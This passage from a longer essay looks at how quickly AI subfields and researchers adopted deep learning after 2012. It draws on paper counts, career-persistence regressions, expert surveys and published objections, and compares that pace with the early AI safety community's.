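| 2014 | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| 2015 | 35% | 52% | 66% |
| 2016 | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| 2017 | 65% | 79% | 87% |

In both cases the field appears to have reached half in 2015, a year before it did. This kind of error makes AI researchers look quicker than they were, and so makes AI safety researchers look slow by comparison.

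The effect on the Nesta result depends on whether posting habits changed. If deep learning papers were always twice as likely as other papers to be on arXiv, their true share was about 1.5% before 2012 and 8% afterwards, still roughly a fivefold rise. If both kinds were equally likely to be posted before 2012 and the difference appeared only later, the true share rose from 3% to 8%, less than threefold.

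Posting habits could explain the whole rise only if deep learning papers went from being as likely as other papers to be on arXiv to being almost six times as likely. The gap between ICML and ICRA in 2017 was only a little over fourfold. A sixfold gap is possible, since some areas of computer science hardly used arXiv, but it seems much more likely that most of the rise was real. Submissions to ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013, also grew from 67 in its first year to 647 in 2017.

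### Which algorithms language researchers named

Counting every paper that a conference accepted avoids the arXiv problem. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles*, did this for 4,641 ACL papers from 1979 to 2015. A doctoral student went through the papers and compiled a dictionary of every named algorithm. It had 1,840 names for 877 algorithms, since one algorithm can appear as "SVM", "SVMs" or "support-vector machine". A program then searched the full texts for these names, which caught papers that the student had missed. Wang and Zhang ranked the algorithms by how many of each year's papers mentioned them.

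Until 1996 most of the leading entries were grammars, which are sets of rules for how words combine into sentences. Context-free grammar came first in nine of those eighteen years. Statistical methods then replaced grammars at the top. Neural networks ranked fifth in 1998 but were outside the top ten from 1999 to 2013.

| Year | Most-named algorithm | Rank of support vector machines | Rank of neural networks |
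|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Maximum entropy | 4 | Outside the top ten |
| 2005 | Maximum entropy | 2 | Outside the top ten |
| 2006–2013 | Support vector machines | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| 2014 | Support vector machines | 1 | 9 |
| 2015 | Neural networks | 2 | 1 |

Maximum entropy is another statistical method for sorting items into categories. Rising from outside the top ten to first place in two years is very fast. In 2015, gradient descent and its stochastic version, which researchers use to train neural networks, among other things, came third and fourth. Word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, came fifth.

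The ranking has two weaknesses as a measure of adoption. It gives no shares, so neural networks could have come first in 2015 even if well under half the papers named them. Also, a paper can name an algorithm without using it. The share of papers naming support vector machines peaked in 2015, the year neural networks overtook them. Wang and Zhang suggest that classic algorithms keep appearing because researchers compare new methods with them. BLEU, which scores translations automatically but does not produce them, ranked second every year from 2009 to 2013.

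Word2vec's high rank is ambiguous too. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) points out that the networks that produce such word vectors are shallow. A researcher could download the vectors and feed them to a support vector machine without ever training a deep network.

Other counts of language papers also point to roughly 2015. In *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022) looked for words that changed meaning in 36,645 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers from ACL and other language conferences. They used a language model to turn each use of a word into a list of numbers based on the surrounding text. For every possible dividing year, they compared the average list up to that year with the average afterwards. After correcting for how often the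 word occurred, they took the year with the largest difference as the turning point. "Representations", "network" and "decoder" changed meaning between 2013 and 2017. "Attention" changed around 2015, from its everyday sense to the name of a part of a neural network that gives more weight to some words than to others.

Titles are less precise evidence. *The State of NLP Literature* (Mohammad, 2019) counted the words in the titles of 44,896 papers from the same archive. "Statistical machine", nearly always followed by "translation", became common in the early 2000s and then declined as "neural machine" rose. "Neural machine" made notable gains from 2016 to mid-2019. This timing fits the translation contests, where neural systems first won most language pairs in 2016.

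*Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of the titles that language researchers cite, places the surge in words such as "deep", "neural" and "recurrent" after 2016, later than the other dates. But it compares 2010 to 2015 with 2016 to 2021, and any change in the middle of the decade would appear as a difference between those periods. The result is therefore compatible with 2015 but does little to confirm it.

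### Changing vocabulary at AI conferences

For AI research more broadly, Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020), in *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field*, used 37,464 AI papers that researchers had posted to arXiv between 2007 and 2016. They trained word2vec separately on each year's papers and then lined up the yearly results so that they could compare them. To see how a word's meaning moved, they measured how close it was to each of two other words:

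d = log(similarity to first word / similarity to second word)

For the word "deep", d is positive when it is closer to "rigorous" and negative when it is closer to "neural". d fell by about 0.23 a year on average, with a noticeable drop in 2012. AI researchers used to write about deep results or deep understanding, but they increasingly wrote about deep networks.

Zhu and his colleagues connect the step with AlexNet, but AlexNet appeared only in October 2012, and few people could have written a paper in response before the year ended. The step seems more likely to come from work already under way, perhaps including the speech recognition results of 2011. The measure tracks what authors meant by "deep", not how many of them worked on deep learning, so a small but prolific group could have changed the word's average meaning by itself.

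They also made word clouds, pictures in which more frequent words appear larger, from the abstracts of papers at four conferences.

| Conference | Earlier vocabulary | Later vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | Learning from features | Deep networks, gradients, generative models |
| AAAI (all of AI) | Domain adaptation in 2009, kernel methods in 2012 | Neural networks and deep learning in 2016 |
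| ACL (language) | Spam and opinion analysis in 2011, "Bayesian" and "logistic" in 2013 | Neural models in 2015 |
| ICASSP (speech and signals) | "Networks", "analysis" and "approach" in 2008 | "Neural network" and "estimation" in 2016 |

The kernel methods in the AAAI row, a family best known for support vector machines, belong to statistical learning. So AAAI's vocabulary seems to have shifted from statistical learning to deep learning within four years. The ACL row agrees well with Wang and Zhang's ranking.

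This is weak evidence for the early years, because few conference papers were on arXiv then. The large words in the 2009 cloud for AAAI include "frustratingly", "easy", "domain" and "adaptation", which form the title of a well-known paper, so that one paper may account for all the apparent interest in domain adaptation that year. The two clouds for ICASSP are eight years apart, which is too long to date any change between them.

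### The decline of logic and rules

Symbolic AI declined well before deep learning became popular. For *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Hao counted words in every abstract in arXiv's artificial intelligence section from 1993 to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, those associated with knowledge-based systems, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", fell the most in use, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. Hao writes that researchers had moved away from knowledge-based systems by the early 2000s because useful systems needed too many hand-written rules, which made them slow and expensive to build.

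Several methods competed to take their place through the 1990s and 2000s: neural networks, support vector machines, Bayesian networks (which represent probabilities with a diagram of causes and effects) and evolutionary algorithms (which improve programs by imitating natural selection). Neural networks became the most mentioned only in the early 2010s. The order was the same at ACL, where statistical methods replaced grammars around 1997 and neural networks replaced statistical methods almost two decades later.

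This makes it hard to date symbolic AI's adoption of deep learning. The share of papers about logic can fall without any logicians changing their minds. Suppose 100 of the 200 papers posted in one year are about logic, and fifteen years later 150 of 1,000 are. The share has fallen from 50% to 15%, but the number of logic papers has grown, and perhaps none of the logicians has switched. Hao's figures show that people working on other things came to outnumber symbolic researchers on arXiv, but not how many symbolic researchers switched, retired or carried on. Some may have posted their work in arXiv's separate section for logic in computer science, where her count would have missed them.

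As in the ImageNet contest, newcomers can make a field appear to have switched to deep learning faster than its existing members did. The early AI safety community was too small and too new for newcomers to obscure the members who were slow to switch.

### What a keyword shows about belief

A paper with a deep learning term in its abstract might develop a new network, use an existing one to label photographs, or test one to expose its weaknesses. A topic model can easily assign all of these papers to the same topic.

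Authors also had reasons to use deep learning terms whatever they believed about the future of AI. In the Nesta data, deep learning papers received an average of 6.2 citations a year, and other papers 2.5. Much of that gap may come from differences between subjects, since many people worked in machine learning and needed papers to cite. But an ambitious doctoral student in 2016 could still see that deep learning papers attracted more attention.

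Keyword counts can also miss deep learning papers. Mohammad notes that early authors put "neural" in their titles to distinguish their work, and that by 2019 the word no longer distinguished one language paper from another. A researcher who took deep learning for granted might leave it out. Title counts therefore probably exaggerate interest in the early years, when the word was fashionable, and understate adoption once deep learning was standard.

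As with contest entries, researchers can use a method without expecting it to last. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, commented on Hao's results in January 2019, when neural networks were clearly ahead. He pointed out that each decade had its own favourite technique, including support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks in the 2010s, and saw no reason for the 2020s to be different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. The forecast was wrong, but it was a reasonable inference from the field's history.

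### Adoption dates for each subfield

None of these counts gives the year deep learning first made up half of a subfield's papers. The closest substitutes are the year neural networks became the most common method and the range of years in which a conference's vocabulary changed.

| Subfield | Date from paper counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 2015 | Neural networks become the most-named algorithm at ACL |
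| General AI conferences | Between 2012 and 2016 | AAAI word clouds, from few papers |
| Speech | Between 2008 and 2016 | ICASSP word clouds, too far apart to be useful |
| Machine learning | None | NeurIPS vocabulary changes, but without a clear turning point |
| Vision | None | One of the clearest rises after 2012, but smoothed over three years |
| Symbolic AI | None | Decline begins before deep learning's rise |

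For language, a date of 2015 gives a lag of three years from AlexNet. The lag could be longer if the field had a separate signal date, because language researchers had strong results before AlexNet. Young and colleagues credit Ronan Collobert and his co-authors with showing that a simple deep network could beat most of the best existing systems on several tasks, such as picking out names and labelling parts of speech. Those results came out in 2011, which would make the lag four years. Translation groups mostly switched later than 2015, so a single date for language doesn't fit all of the field.

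Vision has no date here, although it is the best-known case. The contest date of 2013 applies to people who entered ImageNet, and ordinary vision researchers probably switched later. Larger datasets don't necessarily help. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares 106,622 papers from thirteen leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, including papers on vision, language and machine learning, but its twelve measures cover citations, collaboration and authors, not the methods the papers used.

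A much smaller study could fill the gap. Someone could read 200 randomly chosen papers from each year of a leading vision conference and note whether each one used or studied deep learning. This would give the yearly share to within about seven percentage points, and the reader could exclude papers that only mention neural networks in passing.

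## Career records of machine learning researchers

Distinguishing researchers who changed their methods from newcomers requires following the same people over time. Bao and colleagues took 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two oldest leading machine learning conferences, and tracked their papers at both conferences until 2022. By 2013 these researchers had been publishing for more than a decade on average, so they are the kind of established specialist people have in mind when they say that almost everyone in AI was slow.

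Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but those papers eventually received somewhat fewer citations. The study doesn't report how many of the 5,359 researchers took up deep learning, or when.

### Measuring how far a researcher moved

The central measure, persistence, is how similar a researcher's papers in a given year are to their earlier papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Bao and his colleagues used SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and compared the lists. The score depends on methods as well as subjects, so a researcher who keeps studying face recognition but switches from support vector machines to neural networks scores lower than one who stays with support vector machines.

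Most researchers have many earlier papers and only one or two new ones, and comparing a large set with a small one makes the two look less alike than they are. The team therefore drew a random sample from the larger set, equal in size to the smaller one, and measured the similarity. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The typical similarity score was about 41.

There are two outcomes for each year. Productivity is the number of papers a researcher published at the two conferences. Impact is the average citation rank of those papers among all papers from the same conference and year, so an impact of 70 means that they had more citations than about 70% of the others. In simplified form, the regression for impact is

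impact = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × after + controls + αᵢ + γₜ

The variable "after" is 1 from 2013 on and 0 before. The constant αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between researchers, such as talent, and γₜ absorbs differences between years that are shared by all researchers. The controls are the researcher's impact in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of the coauthors. Because of αᵢ, the estimates come from comparing years within one career, which shows whether the same person's papers did worse in the years when they resembled the older work more closely. β₁ measures this relationship before 2013, and β₂ measures how much it changed afterwards.

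### Citations and output after 2013

Before 2013, persistence made almost no difference to impact. From 2013 on, each extra point of persistence was associated with 0.16 to 0.20 percentile points less impact than before, depending on the controls.

Take a researcher with a persistence of 61, which is 20 points above average. In the version with the most controls, β₁ is −0.002 and β₂ is −0.177, so the expected difference in impact is

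20 × (−0.002 − 0.177) ≈ −3.6 percentile points

The matching figures for productivity are 0.023 and 0.005, which add up to 0.028, so the model predicts 20 × 0.028, or 0.56, more papers a year. If this researcher would have had an impact of 50 and published two papers a year at average persistence, the model predicts an impact of about 46 and about 2.6 papers a year. Many people would accept that loss of impact in exchange for the extra papers. The model also explains only about 3% of the variation in impact that remains after allowing for lasting differences between researchers and differences between years, so a researcher could easily have missed the pattern in their own record.

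The penalty also appeared late. Bao and his colleagues estimated it separately for each year, using 2012 as the baseline, and found no penalty in the early years.

| Year | Change in impact per point of persistence | Change for 20 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −0.03 | −0.7 |
| 2014 | +0.05 | +1.0 |
| 2015 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| 2018 | −0.12 | −2.4 |
| 2020 | −0.17 | −3.4 |
| 2022 | −0.28 | −5.5 |

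The yearly estimates are rough, and only the one for 2022 is clearly distinguishable from chance, but they drift consistently. Someone who kept working on kernel methods until 2015 would have seen no sign in their citations that this was a mistake. So even in machine learning, people who weren't competing for a lower error rate could go several years without a clear sign that they should switch to deep learning.

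Most researchers moved only part of the way. About 60% of the yearly records after 2012 have a persistence between 25 and 50. A 2025 version of the study concluded that people who kept some connection to their old expertise did best, but the revised analysis doesn't support this for individuals, whose average impact falls as persistence rises. Bao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have settled in the middle because they wanted both citations and papers, or because retraining was demanding and risky. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, researchers could have understood what was happening and still responded slowly.

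It is also unclear how much of the citation penalty came from persistence itself. A researcher who stays with a topic that others are leaving will lose citations whatever the quality of the work. When the team ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth, so the topic's falling popularity explains some of it but apparently not most. The team also compared 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, but their impact was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Bao and colleagues attribute this weaker result to a cruder design, which gives each person a single label for the whole decade. That is plausible, but the extra output is still much better established than the lost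 citations.

### Who moved least

Productive researchers and those in long-standing teams changed least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, so going from one paper to four would mean a rise of almost ten points, about half the gap in the worked example. Persistence also rose by about two points for each earlier paper a researcher had written, on average, with that year's coauthors, and this increase was greater in larger teams.

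Bao and colleagues summarise this as slower adaptation by previously successful researchers. That is true if success means publishing many papers, but being highly cited made little difference. A researcher who moved from the 25th to the 75th citation percentile would be expected to gain less than one point of persistence.

A more serious problem with reading these figures as resistance to deep learning is that the regression combines all the years from 2003 to 2022, and it again compares years within a career. It shows that people tend to stick with a line of work after a productive year, which was probably as true in 2006 as in 2016, but not that productive people became especially reluctant to move once deep learning appeared. Bao and colleagues' explanation does fit the later period, though: someone whose current methods reliably produce four papers a year has more to lose by starting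 again.

Teams that kept publishing often changed by taking on new people. After 2013, the share of first-time coauthors rose, and coauthors had written fewer earlier papers together on average. An established researcher could adopt deep learning by working with a student who already knew it, without retraining.

### The conferences themselves

In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR because they felt deep learning needed its own conference. Only 65 of the 5,359 established researchers submitted papers to the first meeting, but they accounted for about two thirds of all submissions and more than three quarters of the accepted papers. The earliest organised support for deep learning therefore came largely from about 1% of the established researchers rather than from outsiders to the older conferences.

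To see whether ICML and NeurIPS followed, Bao and his colleagues extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and compared how often each ICLR keyword appeared at the older conferences in the same year. The gap narrowed over the following decade, as the fifty topics that had been most overrepresented at ICLR became more common at the other two. The keyword counts are consistent with reviewers coming to prefer deep learning, but also with its practitioners submitting more papers.

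ICML and NeurIPS moved closer to ICLR, while the typical paper in a collection of 579,973 that Microsoft's database classed as machine learning or deep learning moved further away. Six traditional topics also declined at the two conferences before they declined in the wider literature. Many papers in the collection presumably apply machine learning to other subjects, and their authors had less reason to follow the latest methods. Even so, the people in the career study came from the fast-moving part of the field, and a sample of ordinary machine learning researchers would probably look slower. This helps the defence of safety researchers if they are compared with AI research as a whole, but not if they are compared with the leading conferences.

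### What persistence leaves out

A researcher could score high on persistence while working on deep learning. LeCun would count as persistent for continuing to work on neural networks in 2015, while a researcher who gave up support vector machines for Bayesian networks would count as adaptable. This problem may show up in the data. Researchers whose work before 2013 was slightly closer to deep learning than the median published more afterwards than those slightly further away (1.65 papers a year against 1.50). They also seem to have changed their work a little less, since it was already closer to deep learning.

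Researchers drop out of the records when they stop publishing at the two conferences. The number with a usable record fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, partly because the study included only people who had published by 2012, so newcomers could not replace those who left. Those who left tended to be junior, with fewer papers and citations than those who stayed, but they had not been noticeably more persistent. If their later work had been cited at the same rate as before, the penalty for persistence would be slightly larger than the main estimate. If it had received no citations, the penalty would disappear, but this is an extreme assumption because other researchers kept citing their older papers.

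The missing researchers matter more for dating the acceptance of deep learning than for estimating citations. A researcher might be missing because they stuck with an unfashionable method until reviewers lost interest, or because they joined Google in 2013 to build neural networks, and the data don't distinguish the two. The study also didn't identify safety researchers, so it can't compare their careers with anyone else's.

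### Seniority and new ideas in other sciences

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, established researchers in any field would be slow to accept deep learning, and safety researchers would not be unusual. The evidence for his claim is mixed.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the increase was largest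 among very highly cited papers. Most of the additional authors had not been active in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

The stars had not obviously been blocking anyone, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award US government health research grants and three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. The growth was also smaller in subfields where researchers mostly worked with each other, about 7% compared with 14% in more open ones. That difference could be due to chance, although two other measures of how closed a subfield was showed a difference in the same direction.

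This is good evidence that prominent people can shape who enters a small field. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to a revolution, because most of the subfields were changing in ordinary, gradual ways. Azoulay and colleagues note that tests have found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

Research on age and novelty has found average differences between younger and older scientists. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that scientists early in their careers were more likely to try out newer ideas, as Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported. A larger study by researchers at Pittsburgh and Chicago, described in Pittwire (2026), found that older scientists produce fewer ideas that displace existing ones. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, partly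 attributes this to colleagues who push well-known scholars back towards the work that made them famous, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. But the pattern could also arise if disruptive people leave academia early, as the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa points out in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*. Older scientists could also produce fewer disruptive ideas without being more likely to reject other people's.

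Plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large moving plates, is the best counterexample. In a 1988 study, Peter Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find when each began to work on the assumption that the continents move. Most geologists still rejected the idea in the early 1960s. Those who had adopted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap narrowed and then reversed only after 1966, when new evidence from the ocean floor and from earthquakes made the theory respectable. Messeri argues that backing a heretical idea can wreck a young scientist's career, while an established scientist can take the risk, and that younger scientists adopt the idea faster once it is safe.

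Deep learning fits this pattern fairly well. Its best-known advocates before 2012 included Hinton and LeCun, who had been researchers for decades, and established researchers dominated the first ICLR. The many newcomers at ImageNet arrived after AlexNet had removed most of the risk of working on deep learning. Seniority by itself therefore doesn't predict well who was late to accept it.

### A small community with a few leaders

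On the measures in the career study, early safety researchers should have found it easy to change direction. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, held its first research workshop a month after AlexNet's victory, so its researchers had few technical papers and had hardly worked together. Decades of investment in an older method can't explain why MIRI kept to its mathematical agenda. Its researchers could have become attached to the agenda later, as they began to publish papers on it and formed a settled team.

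Safety theorists who wrote mainly for people with the same agenda had no citation ranking to fall in, so they lacked even the slow correction that machine learning researchers received from falling in theirs.

The life science results suggest that change in AI safety would come mainly from newcomers with other methods, and that some of them might stay out while a few prominent figures defined the subject. It is uncertain how far these results apply. A machine learning researcher who wanted to study safety did not need the leaders' approval to run an experiment or publish it, but might have assumed that the leaders' mathematics was the whole subject and stayed away.

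We can't predict a particular delay from this evidence, because an average over thousands of careers is a poor guide to a dozen people. The AI safety community could have switched years before machine learning did if its leaders were like the senior geologists of 1963, or long after if they were committed to another approach.

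## Surveys, interviews and published objections from AI researchers

Surveys, interviews and essays suggest that many AI researchers used deep learning for years while doubting that it would lead to general AI. These sources provide evidence of what researchers expected, while contest entries, papers and career records mostly show which methods they used.

### Expert opinion in 2012 and 2013

The best-timed survey came from inside the AI safety community. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts on behalf of FHI, which Bostrom had founded. They sent the first invitations in November 2012, a month after Hinton's group presented AlexNet, and the last in May 2013.

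| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The experts saw a list of seventeen research approaches and ticked those that "might contribute the most" to human-level AI. The survey defined this as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Neural networks came fourth, ticked by 39.6% of the experts. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by algorithms from the study of the brain and integrated cognitive architectures, which combine abilities such as memory and reasoning in one design, with 42.0%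 each. Faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), the other two ingredients of AlexNet's success, came just behind neural networks. Logic-based systems had 21.3%.

Müller and Bostrom give only the combined share for neural networks. They report no significant differences between the groups, except that 46% of the general AI group and none of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. But with groups this small, even a large difference could fail to be significant. For the general AI group and the most cited authors, the gap would have to exceed roughly

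1.96 × √(0.396 × 0.604 × (1/72 + 1/29)) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percentage points. The leading authors could therefore have been much cooler towards neural networks than the general AI enthusiasts, or much warmer, without the survey detecting it.

The 39.6% also probably overstates how many respondents expected neural networks to lead to general AI. The percentages for all the options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone who ticked neural networks may not have thought them the most likely route. One respondent complained, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, that the list included neural networks but not machine learning in general. People who expected some kind of machine learning to succeed may have ticked neural networks as the closest option, or left the box empty.

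Some sceptics refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, but only three then responded, too few to show whether the experts who didn't respond held different views.

In the months after AlexNet, most of these experts probably did not expect deep learning to produce general AI. But they hadn't dismissed neural networks, since nearly twice as many chose them as chose logic.

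### Why vision reviewers rejected a neural network paper

In a 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described how hostile vision researchers had been to neural networks. They recalled that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around the time of AlexNet. The reviewers objected that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

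Most vision researchers then believed that a vision system had to be designed by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. If a paper is meant to add to that understanding, a network that gets all its knowledge from labelled examples contributes little, so LeCun's group couldn't have answered this objection with a lower error rate. Yet after AlexNet the same community switched to deep networks "over the next year or two", which the Toronto team calls impressive.

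The winners wrote this account of one rejection about five years after they won, and they had some reason to remember the opposition as more stubborn than it was. Leading conferences reject most papers, and the reviewers may have had other complaints that nobody retold. The account agrees with Andrew Gordon Wilson's memory of a stigma around deep learning, but he was also looking back after its success.

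### Language researchers in 2015

Christopher Manning of Stanford gave the 2015 presidential address of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the ACL conference. He wrote in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, a printed version of part of the address, that deep learning had been reaching computational linguistics in small waves for several years, but that 2015 seemed to be the year when its "full force" hit the main conferences. Neural networks became the most-named algorithm at ACL that same year.

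Some machine learning researchers expected deep learning to disrupt language research further. At a workshop that summer, Neil Lawrence compared language research to "a rabbit in the headlights" of deep learning, waiting to be run over. But Michael Jordan, another leading figure in machine learning, thought deep learning's results were weaker in language than in vision, and was not convinced that feeding huge amounts of data to a black box was the right approach to language.

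Manning accepted the first of Jordan's doubts and largely rejected the second. Deep learning had cut errors by a quarter or a half in speech and vision, but its gains in language had been more modest, and he thought they could easily stay that way. He suggested that dramatic improvements might only be possible in tasks that start from a raw signal, such as sound. He also noted that most of the gains in language had come from word vectors, such as word2vec's, rather than from deep networks.

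Manning advised colleagues not to panic, because their field was about language, whose problems would remain whichever learning method was best. He wanted researchers to spend less effort on beating each other's scores and more on questions from linguistics. One of his examples is John Dryden's phrase "the not observing this rule", in which "observing" follows "the", as a noun would, but takes a direct object, as a verb would. In a grammar with fixed categories, it has to be one or the other. A neural network represents a word by numbers, so it can place the word partway between noun and verb, which Manning thought closer to the truth. In 1994, his former classmate Whitney Tabor had used a small network with two hidden layers to model how "kind of" drifted from its literal meaning (a kind of fish) to its use as a softener (kind of hungry).

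Manning, a language researcher, had helped to create GloVe, a popular alternative to word2vec, and he expected deep models to prove useful. His caution is more informative because he was well placed to judge neural methods and already used them. In 2015 he thought their advantage might stay small, but neural systems won most of the translation contests the following year.

### What language researchers remembered

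Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers, 18 from universities and 8 from industry, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. They asked how the field had changed during the researchers' careers. They chose people to cover different career stages, employers and research areas, and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews lasted about an hour. Several team members independently labelled the themes in the transcripts and agreed on a common set of labels. Someone who had not been at the interview then applied those labels.

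The researchers described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, many people try the new method on every task they can find, which one interviewee called "following the bandwagon". This work is fairly easy and likely to succeed, but most interviewees had little respect for it. Once the easy improvements run out, people study the method's flaws or look for something different. One interviewee who had worked in vision recalled that in the years after AlexNet, every other paper seemed to adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a new dataset. Some interviewees had done such work early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. A paper from the bandwagon phase is therefore poor evidence that its author expected much of deep learning.

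Software gave researchers another reason to switch to deep learning. One interviewee recalled that before the mid-2010s, researchers spent about 90% of their time rebuilding other people's systems. Free software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch then made neural networks much easier to build, while anyone who wanted to try something else had to do more of the work themselves. One researcher said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". A safety theorist working on proofs would have felt very little of this pressure.

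Some of the older interviewees blamed the neglect of neural networks before 2011 on the demand for measurable results. They said the US defence research agency DARPA had once funded speculative ideas without asking for much in return, but in the early 2000s began to require better scores every year. Other interviewees thought measurement had rescued the field from methods that people liked for their elegance but that didn't work very well.

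By the early 2020s, several interviewees were worried about a deep learning "monoculture". One complained that everyone converges on a single approach and abandons everything else. Another had seen colleagues from linguistics leave because the emphasis on machine learning alienated them. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT, a language network that Google researchers had released in 2018 for others to adapt. A paper could cite BERT without using it, but many others must have used different networks, so more than half of language research papers almost certainly used deep learning by then. This gives a latest plausible date for reaching the halfway point, which the word counts could not provide.

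The interviews are less useful for finding out what people believed in 2012. Gururaja and colleagues spoke only to researchers with at least three publications in the field, so the linguists who left appear only in other people's accounts. Almost all the interviewees worked in the United States. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, just as OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and people who had just watched neural networks become famous could easily misremember having expected it. The team checked the interviews against citations and word counts in the Anthology. Those data can show that methods changed, but not what anyone privately thought of them.

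### The case from symbolic AI

Symbolic researchers had objected to neural networks for longer. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) describe the history of AI as a conflict between the symbolic camp and the "connectionists", who built neural networks. They write that the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists. By 2018, deep learning was dominant and symbolic researchers felt ignored.

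In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works on reasoning with logic and probability, separates two ways of building AI. To recognise a dog wearing a hat, a model-based system would represent knowledge about dogs and hats and reason with it. A function-based system fits a complicated curve from the pixels to the answer, much as a student fits a line to measurements. Darwiche admits that the success of the function-based approach surprised mainstream AI researchers and many machine learning researchers.

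Darwiche thought this success revealed more about the tasks than about neural networks. Recognising objects and speech had turned out to be simple enough for curve fitting, given enough data and computing power. People had also lowered their standards. Early translation researchers wanted something close to a human translator, and tested systems by translating a sentence from English to Russian and back. By 2017, readers of a foreign web page were grateful for the gist. Darwiche compared the abilities of neural networks to those of animals such as eagles, which see better than any machine but don't build telescopes.

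Darwiche's deeper objection was that a function can't deal with new situations the way a model can. He borrowed an illustration from Judea Pearl, a pioneer of reasoning about causes. A driver following a list of left and right turns is stuck if a road closes, but a driver with a map can work out another route. No list of reasonable length could include instructions for every possible combination of closed roads. For the same reason, he argued, only a model can properly answer "why" and "what if" questions.

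Darwiche also treated his doubts about deep learning as a reason to dismiss the AI safety community's main concern. He thought that nothing that had happened in AI came close to justifying fears of catastrophe, and that people held such fears because researchers had explained recent progress badly. In a footnote, he passed on a remark by his colleague Michael Wellman that the surprise should remind everyone how suddenly AI can advance.

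Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published the best-known objections. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) gives ten and suggests that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". Several are versions of a problem he had demonstrated in 1997 with a simple experiment. He trained small networks to repeat numbers given in binary, with one unit for each digit, and used only even numbers. The networks learned those and could repeat some even numbers they hadn't seen. But when he gave them 15 (1111 in binary), they answered 14 (1110), whereas a person would see at once that the rule is to copy the input. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit had always been off during training, and the networks had learned to keep it off.

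Marcus argued that the large networks of 2018 had the same weakness, doing well on cases that resembled their training data and badly on cases that didn't. For example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a short passage. When they added one irrelevant sentence to the passage, such as a made-up claim about another quarterback in another game, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Another network played the video game Breakout better than people, but it failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly up the screen.

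He also objected that a network's answers are hard to explain, that it is hard to build in what people already know about a subject, and that it is hard to tell causes from correlations. He thought common sense lay mostly outside deep learning's scope. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

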